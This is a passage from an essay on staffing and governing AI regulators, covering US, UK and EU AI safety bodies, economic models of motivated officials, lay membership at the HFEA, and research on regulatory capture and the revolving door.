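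Commerce appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute in April 2024, to design and run tests of frontier models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also lists his colleagues. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a former White House aide, and the others included a NIST engineer, an anthropologist who had run a university AI division, a lawyer who had run agency operations, and a political philosopher. Christiano was the only one of the seven leaders who had developed language models at a leading laboratory. That may be enough, since an institute also needs people who can manage budgets and negotiate with other governments, but a single departure can remove much of the leadership's direct knowledge of how developers work.

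In April 2026 the Trump administration picked Collin Burns, who had a similar background, to run CAISI. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and was first author of a 2023 OpenAI paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Within days he no longer had the job, and the press gave two accounts of what had happened.

According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Washington Post reported that the government had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that he had reportedly lasted four days in the job. However, Mitchell (2026) wrote in the conservative Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce had chosen another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still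 completing the paperwork to join. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and on why he left. The Associated Press wrote in November that the government had hired the director and then fired him within days, which is closer to the Post's version, while The Daily Signal repeated its own version in July. The official whom Mitchell quoted gave no reason for the departure, so his statement does not contradict the Post. The motive the Post reported is at least plausible, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mitchell also noted reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using Anthropic's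 newest model at the time.

In either version, a qualified researcher was willing to take the job at government pay, and the government chose him and then changed its mind. If the Post is right, it did so because of where he used to work. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an administration that rules out former employees of one of them loses a sizeable share of the people with first-hand experience of such training. If the Daily Signal is right, the episode may have been an ordinary change of preference, and it would be a mistake to infer a policy from it.

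Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The office funds much of American research in physics and other sciences, so the job was reasonable preparation for managing scientists. But he was not an AI researcher, and he stayed for three months.

Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike Christiano and Burns, he has run a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. He was mostly friendly to business there but brought enforcement cases against the cryptocurrency industry, which was also new and technical. His predecessor as the White House's AI "czar", David Sacks,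 was a venture capitalist.

Clayton also agrees with the president on the main policy question. In a CNBC interview the month before his appointment, he rejected calls to pause AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Presidents normally appoint people who share their views to such posts. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so its chairman would have little room to act on a different view even if his staff persuaded him of one.

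In both 2024 and 2026, the Commerce Department identified someone whom most specialists would consider qualified, so this is not quite the failure Yudkowsky predicted, in which officials trust whatever sounds plausible. The 2026 failure was apparently political, and better technical advice to the people who made the decision might not have prevented it.

### Keeping the post and the authority

Kelly left in February 2025, a year after her appointment and two weeks after Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under her the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. A change of director is normal under a new administration, but the position of the rest of the staff was more worrying. The government can easily dismiss new federal employees during their probationary period, and because the institute was barely a year old,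 many of its staff were still in theirs.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Slides that NIST (2025) presented that month described the new centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The centre kept evaluating models, although many observers had expected that work to end when its name lost the word "safety". It published studies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and in May 2026 Fall announced that the centre was expanding its testing with companies. The technical staff could therefore go on doing much the same job under the new name.

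CAISI suffered a more serious loss of authority on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order.

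There is a case for the change, because a detailed public account of how well a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers, and the NSA has far more experience of the subject than a small office at NIST. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted this case in a letter of 26 June, but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much of it as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. By November CAISI had still published nothing further, according to the Associated Press.

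The loss of published evaluations also affects recruitment, because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and public work is one of the few things a government can offer that a secretive company often can't. It weakens oversight too, because outsiders who cannot read an evaluation cannot tell whether the evaluators were competent. The government may now have better testers inside the NSA than it had before, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

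Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which presented Fall as the next director, praised the scientific leadership he would bring and did not call the appointment temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while keeping that job. Sixteen weeks later there was still no permanent director.

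Meanwhile, other parts of the government took on work that CAISI might have expected to do. The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*). In November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton against foreign and criminal misuse of American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Each new body needs staff who understand AI, so the government now needs more experts but has left its main group of them without a leader.

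In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said this was because coordination with Commerce had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. By 8 November the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

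People who follow the centre disagree about what this means. Some think being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which it clearly needs. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that inconvenience the technology companies. Both could be right, since an evaluator close to the president has more influence than one in a Commerce Department laboratory but can also lose it very quickly. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that gutting agencies undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

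The centre rests on decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries, which their successors can reverse. Congress could give it more protection. In March 2026, three weeks before the Burns affair, the America First Policy Institute urged Congress to authorise the centre in law, raise its funding and protect its mission from political turnover. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has also called for making it a permanent unit of NIST. A statute would not have saved Burns, since presidents and their secretaries would presumably still choose the director. But it could set the centre's duties, and a duty to publish would have made the June 2026 order much harder to give.

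### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has avoided most of these troubles, though it has little more legal protection. It is part of a government department, so a minister could reorganise it without a vote in Parliament. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and its senior researchers largely stayed when Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Both main parties had reason to support an institute that gave Britain a prominent role in the field. American experts lacked such cross-party support once their institute became associated with one president.

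Britain's AI Security Institute has succeeded in hiring AI researchers, but this doesn't show whether the same people would stay at a regulator. The institute cannot demand access to a model or impose a fine, and developers cooperate partly because a bad result carries no penalty. Conflict-of-interest rules would restrict staff more at a regulator, because a decision to block a release could change the value of shares that a new recruit had recently owned.

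The European Union's AI Office is the nearest thing to an actual regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The Commission planned in 2024 for the office to have about 140 staff, and it had more than 125 by 2025. Those totals include lawyers, economists, policy specialists, administrators and units that promote European AI, so the number of people able to examine a frontier model is considerably smaller. The office recruited many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who lack the tenure of permanent officials. A new contract agent at the lowest grade earned roughly an eighth of what a new PhD could receive at an American company.

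The Office has partly made up for this by using outside experts. It appointed academics, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of its code of practice for developers. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers, which the Commission capped at 60 members in 2025. Its members can send the Office a formal alert if they think a model poses a serious risk across the Union. The panel brings in people who would never accept a Commission salary or move to Brussels. But they have other jobs, and the Office decides whether to act on an alert, so its own staff must understand the alert well enough to defend that decision in court.

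The weak point therefore differs from place to place. In the United States it has been appointment and authority: the government found a qualified director and dropped him, then stopped its evaluators from publishing. Low pay and a small budget made matters worse but did not cause either decision. Britain has met all four conditions for a testing institute, though its experts have authority only to test and advise. The European Union has real legal authority, but it is unclear whether it pays enough or has enough technical staff. The Commission's power to fine developers is too recent to show whether those staff can effectively challenge a company that knows its model better than they do.

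## Whether staff who believe in the mission regulate better

The researchers most willing to accept government pay often have strong views about AI, so an agency that recruits them gets their opinions along with their knowledge. A transhumanist who hopes that people will one day merge with machines and a safety advocate who hopes that nobody ever builds a superintelligence might both understand machine learning very well, but the public may share neither hope. Social scientists have studied how conviction, as distinct from competence, affects officials in other parts of government.

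### Why expert officials tend to have an agenda

In *Slackers and Zealots*, the political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked why anyone would become an expert in a government job that pays less than the alternative. Their model has a legislature and an official who may serve for two periods. The result of any policy depends partly on a fact that nobody knows in advance, but that the official can learn at some personal sacrifice. The legislature decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may depart from a default policy.

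"Slackers" in the model care only about pay, while "zealots" also care about policy and want something different from what the legislature wants. Slackers never acquire expertise, because it would bring them nothing, and they leave in the second period, when outside jobs pay more. Zealots will learn and stay, but only if the legislature gives them discretion to use their knowledge to move policy in their own direction. Slackers don't value that discretion, so the model never produces the ideal civil servant, an expert with no agenda.

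A small example shows why a legislature might accept the bargain. Suppose an agency must decide how strict to be with a new class of AI models, and the default strictness is 0. The models are equally likely to prove dangerous or safe. The legislature would want a strictness of 10 if they are dangerous and −10 if they are safe. Only an expert can tell in advance which they are, and the law lets an expert choose any value between −10 and 10. An AI pessimist would like rules 12 points stricter than the legislature would choose, and an AI enthusiast would like them 12 points laxer.

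| Who decides | If the models are dangerous | If the models are safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, with no expert | 10 too lax | 10 too strict | 10 |
| Expert pessimist | correct | 12 too strict | 6 |
| Expert enthusiast | 12 too lax | correct | 6 |

Either biased expert serves the legislature better than no expert, though the advantage would disappear if the official's preference were 20 points away from the legislature's. The two officials have the same average error, but the pessimist burdens harmless AI models and the enthusiast lets dangerous ones through. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature minds both errors equally. A real legislature that feared a catastrophe more than a delay should prefer the pessimist, and one that feared losing new medicines should prefer the enthusiast.

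In the same example, whether the pessimist would bother to learn depends on how long the job is likely to last. With expertise and discretion, the average gap between the outcome and the one the pessimist wants falls from 12 points to 6. Suppose that the effort of learning is equivalent to losing 8 points, and that staying for a second year means forgoing pay worth 2. One year's gain of 6 does not justify the effort, but two years' gain of 12, less 2 for the lost pay, does. If the official might lose the job after a year, learning is worthwhile only if the chance of staying is better than even. Gailmard and Patty likewise conclude that secure jobs encourage officials to acquire expertise. If they are right, the weak job protection of new staff at the American testing institute in 2025 was harmful even where nobody was dismissed.

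Their model also predicts that a government will end up with no experts if pay is too far below the outside offer, if expertise is too hard to acquire, or if officials' views are too far from the legislature's. This can happen even if nearly all potential officials are zealots, because each can take the better-paid job and leave a successor to do the learning. In AI policy, the gap in views is the least stable of these conditions, since an election can change it suddenly. An agency of pessimists may have wide discretion under one president and almost none under the next. If the Washington Post's account of the Burns affair is right, a candidate can lose the job over his presumed sympathies before he has used any discretion.

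The model fits some kinds of AI expertise better than others. Gailmard and Patty exclude skills that are equally valuable elsewhere, because the labour market already rewards people for acquiring them. Machine learning is such a skill. Knowing how to write an enforceable safety rule, or how a particular developer tends to present its test results, is worth more inside an agency. But AI companies hire former officials, so this knowledge has a market too. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that agencies whose staff acquire marketable expertise need quite different personnel policies from agencies whose staff do not. A zealot can also pursue the mission in industry, and may expect to have more influence on AI safety at a leading laboratory than in a government office. An agency that offers such a person discretion then has to compete with that influence as well as with industry pay.

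### When a biased official works harder

Officials who share the public's preferences exactly may not be the most diligent. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that it can be efficient to hire people who are either friendlier or more hostile to their clients than the public is. The client is whoever the official's decision affects, such as a patient, a taxpayer or, here, an AI developer seeking approval for a model.

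A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* considers an official who decides whether a client should receive something and who makes fewer mistakes by working harder. Superiors cannot observe effort, and rewarding it through pay is expensive, so they want someone who already cares about making accurate decisions. An official who cares about clients will want accuracy when it benefits those clients. For example, a patient wants heart surgery only if it is necessary, so a sympathetic doctor has good reason to get the diagnosis right. But a tax cheat wants a careless inspector, so a more hostile inspector will investigate more thoroughly.

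Complaints strengthen the case for staff who are hostile to clients. Clients who are wrongly refused something complain, and an investigation may correct the mistake, but clients keep quiet about mistakes that benefit them. The uncorrected errors therefore tend to favour clients.

Suppose a developer gains A when the regulator approves a safe model and B when it approves a dangerous one, and that half of the models are dangerous. Appeals reverse a share r of wrongful refusals, and later checks catch a share s of wrongful approvals. If A(1 − r) is greater than B(1 − s), careful work by the official helps the developer on balance, so officials sympathetic to the developer will work hardest. If B(1 − s) is greater, hostile officials will work hardest. Let A be 100 and B be 80, because a dangerous model may later embarrass the developer. If appeals overturn half of the wrongful refusals and checks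 catch a tenth of the wrongful approvals, A(1 − r) is 50 and B(1 − s) is 72. In this case the agency should hire hostile officials, even though the developer values an approval more when the model is safe.

AI companies know their products better than any official does and can afford to appeal, so the model implies that a regulator should hire staff who are suspicious of them. Enthusiasts who want each new AI system to succeed would have little reason to look for a hidden fault. The answer changes if the developer knows that it would suffer from the danger too. Yudkowsky thought that people would destroy the world by accident and not on purpose, and a developer who understood that risk would want a careful inspector. But a developer who wrongly believes that its system is safe will still want approval and will sincerely appeal against a refusal.

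The benefit of hostility in the 2004 draft depends on the official's superior being able to see whatever evidence the official has found. A hostile official can then work harder than others but cannot invent a reason to refuse. This safeguard may not work for AI, because evidence about an AI system is often ambiguous. If a model behaves strangely in a test, a pessimist may see deception where an enthusiast sees a badly designed test, and a superior without expertise may be unable to tell who is right. An agency could safely use either official's energy only if someone else could check their conclusions.

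Prendergast's evidence is also limited. In a 1964 survey he cites, 83 per cent of social workers considered service to clients important and 9 per cent mentioned duties to taxpayers or the general public, while studies of the police describe a suspicious and isolated profession. These findings fit the theory but do not test it, since the work may have changed people's attitudes. The same could happen at an AI agency, where years of contact with developers may lead sceptics to adopt the industry's outlook (cultural capture).

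A government that wants sceptics may not get them, because it usually cannot see an applicant's motives. Prendergast shows that a job with real discretion can attract both the people the government most wants and those it least wants. The first group apply to serve the job's purpose and the second to frustrate it. People with milder views are the least likely to apply. At an AI regulator, the applicants might include people who want to catch dangerous models, people who want to block every model, and people who want to hurry approvals along. Higher pay would bring in more moderates, but some would come only for the money and put in less effort, so the agency's average effort could fall.

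This prediction assumes that applicants care about results and do not mind taking part in things they oppose. Prendergast gives the example of a pacifist, who by this logic should join the army to shoot fewer people than the next recruit would, though most pacifists don't join. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI is wrong might likewise refuse to sign a licence for it, even if a less cautious official would then sign instead. An agency that licenses AI may therefore attract fewer of the strongest pessimists than the model predicts, while enthusiasts would have no such objection to working there.

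### The consent of the governed

Even if officials who believe in the mission work harder and know more, citizens might still object that nobody elected them to decide what AI should become. Hibbard made a version of this point at the end of his message of 29 May 2003. He expected an AI to take on the values of whoever built it, so he thought the only safe builder was a democratic government under pressure from a public movement like the environmental and consumer movements. He added that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe outcome for it should also ask for its consent.

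Yudkowsky replied within hours that there is "no divine right of democracy". He wrote that democracy makes people feel infallible without making them so, and that voters' indignation leaves politicians without the humility to face a problem set by nature. Another SL4 subscriber, who signed as Samantha, had written more bluntly the week before that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

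Yudkowsky was right that a vote can't make an unsafe design safe, but Hibbard's argument about consent doesn't require voters to judge designs. Experts may be able to estimate the chance that a system will escape control, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept in return for a cure for cancer, or on whether humanity should want to be succeeded by machines. People who cannot find Iraq on a map can still have a view on those questions, and they will bear the consequences of the answers.

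Yudkowsky himself had earlier warned against the attitude "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others". The warning applies at least as much to a believer in charge of an agency as to a member of Congress, and just as well to a private project that decides the future of AI without asking anyone. Leaving the leading projects alone, as Yudkowsky preferred in 2001, would not have removed the problem of consent, because their founders also had convictions and voters could not remove them.

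Other transhumanists wanted to take part in regulation. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that a conference on machine intelligence had no speaker who would argue for regulation, and proposed James Hughes. Hughes favoured moderate rules against hostile uses of AI and against AI that runs out of control. He said such rules would help ensure that "we are allowed to proceed with technological progress". An official with that aim would have a good reason to prevent disasters, since a disaster might lead to a ban, but would be a poor judge of whether a ban was necessary. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it.

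Legislators can reduce the problem by setting the goals themselves. A statute might define how much risk is acceptable and leave officials to estimate whether a given model exceeds that level. The agency could then use experts who believe in the mission without adopting their goals. But if Gailmard and Patty are right that such people stay because they can influence policy, some may leave. The separation would also be incomplete in practice, because an official estimating a poorly understood risk can lean towards the answer they prefer without being dishonest.

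### The dispute over effective-altruist money

The objection became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported that a network of AI advisers in Washington was funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, Open Philanthropy supported more than a dozen fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had close ties to effective altruism, the movement whose influence NIST staff reportedly feared when Christiano was being considered a few months later.

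Critics thought the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. They also pointed out that a licensing system, which some people in the network favoured, could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had connections with those companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

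In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to report on their most powerful models, as RAND's researchers had recommended.

Open Philanthropy answered that it had not played an active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's defenders could add that congressional offices choose their fellows and supervise them, and that scientists have worked in Congress on outside fellowships since the 1970s. Effective altruists were also not the only donors. Politico also reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that refused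 all sponsored fellows might have had nobody to explain the technology.

The critics showed where the money came from and where the fellows worked, but they did not identify a bill that would have read differently without a fellow. The RAND case is stronger because a recommendation by people with a particular funder became government policy. But the White House might have wanted reporting rules anyway, and the rules might have been sensible whoever paid for the research. Most of the people concerned probably held their views before they received a grant. If so, the donors' influence would come from choosing whom to fund, since they could help people with one set of concerns enter government while people with other concerns stayed outside.

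In Gailmard and Patty's terms, a donor who pays a fellow's salary helps the government by closing part of the gap between government pay and outside pay, but only for zealots the donor chooses. Disclosure would let an office allow for a fellow's likely leanings, but it would not supply fellows with different ones. Public money would do more, because without it legislators have to rely on expertise that others pay for. Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

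### A regulator with a lay majority

Britain has tried to limit the influence of enthusiastic experts on one regulator through rules about who can be a member. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, work that many doctors value but some citizens think is wrong. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, of the 1990 act that created the HFEA, bars three groups from serving as its chair or deputy chair: anyone who has ever been a registered doctor, anyone who has kept or used embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, and anyone who has directly commissioned or funded research of that kind. People from these groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. At least one must be a doctor, and at least one must have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm.

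The minister who makes the appointments has little choice over the balance of lay and professional members. In February 2022 the authority had eight lay members and three professionals, according to HFEA's *23 March 2022 Authority papers* (2022). Of the nine members other than the chair and deputy chair, the law would have allowed only three or four to be professionals. Under HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the chair may also call off a vote at a meeting if professionals form a majority of those present.

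The rule goes back to a committee of inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended a lay chair and substantial lay membership, so that the public could trust the new body not to serve sectional interests. Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* described the resulting act as the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. Parliament thought that people who work with embryos should not have the final say on what society lets them do, but it did not assume that doctors were incompetent or corrupt.

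The authority gets its expertise in other ways. The 1990 act requires its inspectors to have suitable training and experience. A scientific committee of authority members may have up to eleven outside experts, who advise it but cannot vote. Another committee decides whether clinics may test embryos for a particular genetic condition, usually with a specialist adviser and a lawyer present. Its members may not abstain, so lay members cannot leave difficult cases to the doctors.

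Mitochondrial donation shows how this works. The technique uses part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases, and the child has DNA from three people. The HFEA asked a panel of scientists to review its safety several times from 2011. Parliament decided the practice was acceptable and voted in 2015 to permit it. An HFEA committee with a lay majority now decides on each patient separately, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. In 2016 the HFEA also allowed a London laboratory to edit the genes of human embryos for research, so lay control did not lead it to refuse new science in general.

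The arrangement is some evidence against a pessimistic reading of Gailmard and Patty, in which experts won't help unless they get power over policy. The HFEA's advisers already have their knowledge from careers in hospitals and universities, and can offer it for a few days a year. An AI regulator could use academics in the same way, but much of the knowledge it needs exists only inside the companies, so a professor who has never trained a frontier model can't fully replace someone who has.

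Copying the membership rule would also require deciding who counts as a practitioner. If the term meant people who have built or funded AI systems, a campaigner for a permanent ban could sit as a lay member, and so could a transhumanist writer who had never worked in the industry. The HFEA's definition has the same effect. *Meet our Authority members* describes a former member who had been a spokesman for the Church of England and had led a debate on embryo research in its governing assembly. The rule limits a profession's voting power but doesn't restrict members' convictions. A minister who wanted a balance between AI enthusiasts and pessimists would have to consider each appointee's views.

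Lay members are best placed to decide when experts broadly agree about the facts, as the scientists who reviewed mitochondrial donation did. Lay members can then concentrate on whether a practice is acceptable. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems are likely to escape human control, so a lay majority deciding whether to license one would be voting on the science as well as the ethics.

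## Capture by industry and the revolving door

Britain's fertility authority, which licenses work with embryos, limits the people who do that work to a minority of its members. An AI regulator would find it harder to stay independent of the industry, because nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model has worked for one of the firms it would oversee. Many of its staff could also expect to work for those firms later. Opponents of regulation predict that the companies would soon control such an agency, and some supporters think the companies already control AI policy. Whether either claim is right depends on what counts as control and how officials with ties to an industry behave.

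### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it mainly benefits them, because the state can do things for firms that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. In return, an industry could offer politicians votes and money. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938.

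Some later definitions are much broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Read literally, that would include a company persuading an agency to correct a mistake.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets out a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture must say how the rule ought to serve the public interest, in terms that evidence or argument could overturn. They must then show that policy moved away from that goal and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a similar definition for AI, under which capture requires both corporate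 influence and harm to the public.

Suppose an agency requires developers to test whether each new model would help someone make a pathogen, then drops the requirement at the developers' request. If the officials had read the evidence, including the developers' own studies, and concluded that the test predicted nothing, their agreement would be honest and the public would have lost nothing. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is unavoidable and desirable, because officials learn from it how the technology works.

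The officials may instead have had no evidence except what the developers gave them. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how such dependence begins when policymakers recognise that they lack expertise and turn to those who have it. Dependence makes capture easy but is not itself capture. If the developers handed over all their results and the officials misread them, the bad decision was the agency's own mistake. If the developers withheld unfavourable test results to get rid of the rule, the case meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

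Cultural capture fits the test less well. James Kwak, a law professor who wrote about it in Carpenter and Moss's book, sought to explain why financial regulators accepted so much of what banks told them before the 2008 crisis. He suggested that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, consider higher in status, or know socially. ProMarket describes how this could happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose enforcement lawyers are in close contact with the lawyers who defend companies. Those defence lawyers are typically hostile to shareholder class actions. The SEC's staff seldom deal directly with the lawyers who bring such suits, so they may absorb this hostility even if no one offers them anything.

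An AI company that cultivates officials so that they think as it does is acting with intent. But officials and engineers who studied at the same universities and have the same friends may think alike without any company's involvement. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives for AI regulators, warns that people qualified to work in an industry often have the qualifications and contacts to join its regulator, and that this can lead to group-think about the risks. An agency with this problem would not strictly count as captured, because no company intended it, but its decisions might be just as bad. Hiring people from other backgrounds might help, whereas a ban on gifts would not.

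In all these cases the agency has dropped the same rule and may have given the same reason. An investigator could not identify capture from the decision alone, and would also need drafts, records of meetings and some idea of what the companies knew.

### Weak rules and barriers to entry

In Stigler's account, airlines wanted strict regulation because it kept rivals out. Firms can also use their influence to weaken or prevent rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would face weak rules or none, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors.

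Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends largely on which projects it covers. If compliance cost $10 million for each model, it would add only 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, which a company that can afford such a run could easily absorb. For a small firm that adapts an existing model for $1 million, the same rule would multiply the cost by eleven. One of the experts said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to billion-dollar training runs. Another thought, in early 2024, that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not succeeded in commercialising their products, but the companies have far more revenue to protect now.

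A company may also support a rule that makes its existing practice compulsory. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms could avoid new spending this way while forcing competitors to match them. The motive is self-interested, but if the practice is a good one, the public gains and the rule is not a case of capture. Industry support therefore does not settle whether a rule is wise. Economists call a related pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that wanted alcohol sales banned, one for profit and the other on principle.

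Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation would, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Proof of weak capture at an AI agency would be a reason to reform it, but only strong capture would be a reason to close it. Strong capture is much harder to demonstrate, because the critic has to estimate what the companies would have done without an agency.

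Groups other than AI companies would also want to influence a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, notes that capture need not involve corruption and that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. An agency might protect these groups by restricting a useful system, such as one that gives cheap legal advice. This would not be capture by the regulated industry, but it would still harm the people who relied on the system. An official with no ties to AI companies may therefore still not be impartial.

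### Officials and their next employers

Officials who hope to join the industry they regulate might go easy on firms that could hire them, or they might enforce the rules strictly to acquire and display skills that those firms would pay for. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) call the first the "rent seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis.

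They tested both on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 37 had gone to other employers, and 103 had joined private law firms, which might represent companies before the SEC. Almost all the cases settled, so instead of counting victories, the researchers looked at the size of the damages, whether the SEC lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

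In cases that included damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained larger damages than their colleagues. They did not differ from their colleagues in how often cases involved criminal proceedings or named the chief executive as a defendant. The pattern was stronger among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An earlier manuscript, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), reports that moving from the middle of the range of specialisation in such defence work to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent more in damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood that the chief executive was a defendant.

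More capable lawyers may both win more cases and receive better job offers. The researchers controlled for each lawyer's education and experience, but these are crude measures of ability. They add, reasonably, that this makes little difference to policy, since the lawyers with the most relevant offers were not the lenient ones, whichever explanation is right. However, the published study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers.

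The study's main weakness is that it begins when the SEC files charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so earlier and less visibly, by letting an investigation lapse. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this objection in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying POGO had found contacts between current and former staff long before a case reached litigation. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) reported that former SEC employees routinely helped companies influence new rules, counter investigations and win exemptions. Those contacts show an opportunity for influence, but not how often it changed a decision. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas considered the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and thought the risk of capture at the top of the agency had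 gone unexplored.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied individual decisions at the American patent office, using just over a million applications, of which the office granted 63 per cent. Law firms file most applications on behalf of inventors, and they like to hire former examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each narrow technical field, so an examiner who wants to please a firm cannot choose that firm's easiest cases. Supervisors have to review junior examiners' decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny.

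Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Those who left to practise patent law also had grant rates about 4.5 points higher for all applicants. Adding both effects to the average grant rate of 63 per cent would give an application about a 79 per cent chance of success with an examiner whom the firm later hired.

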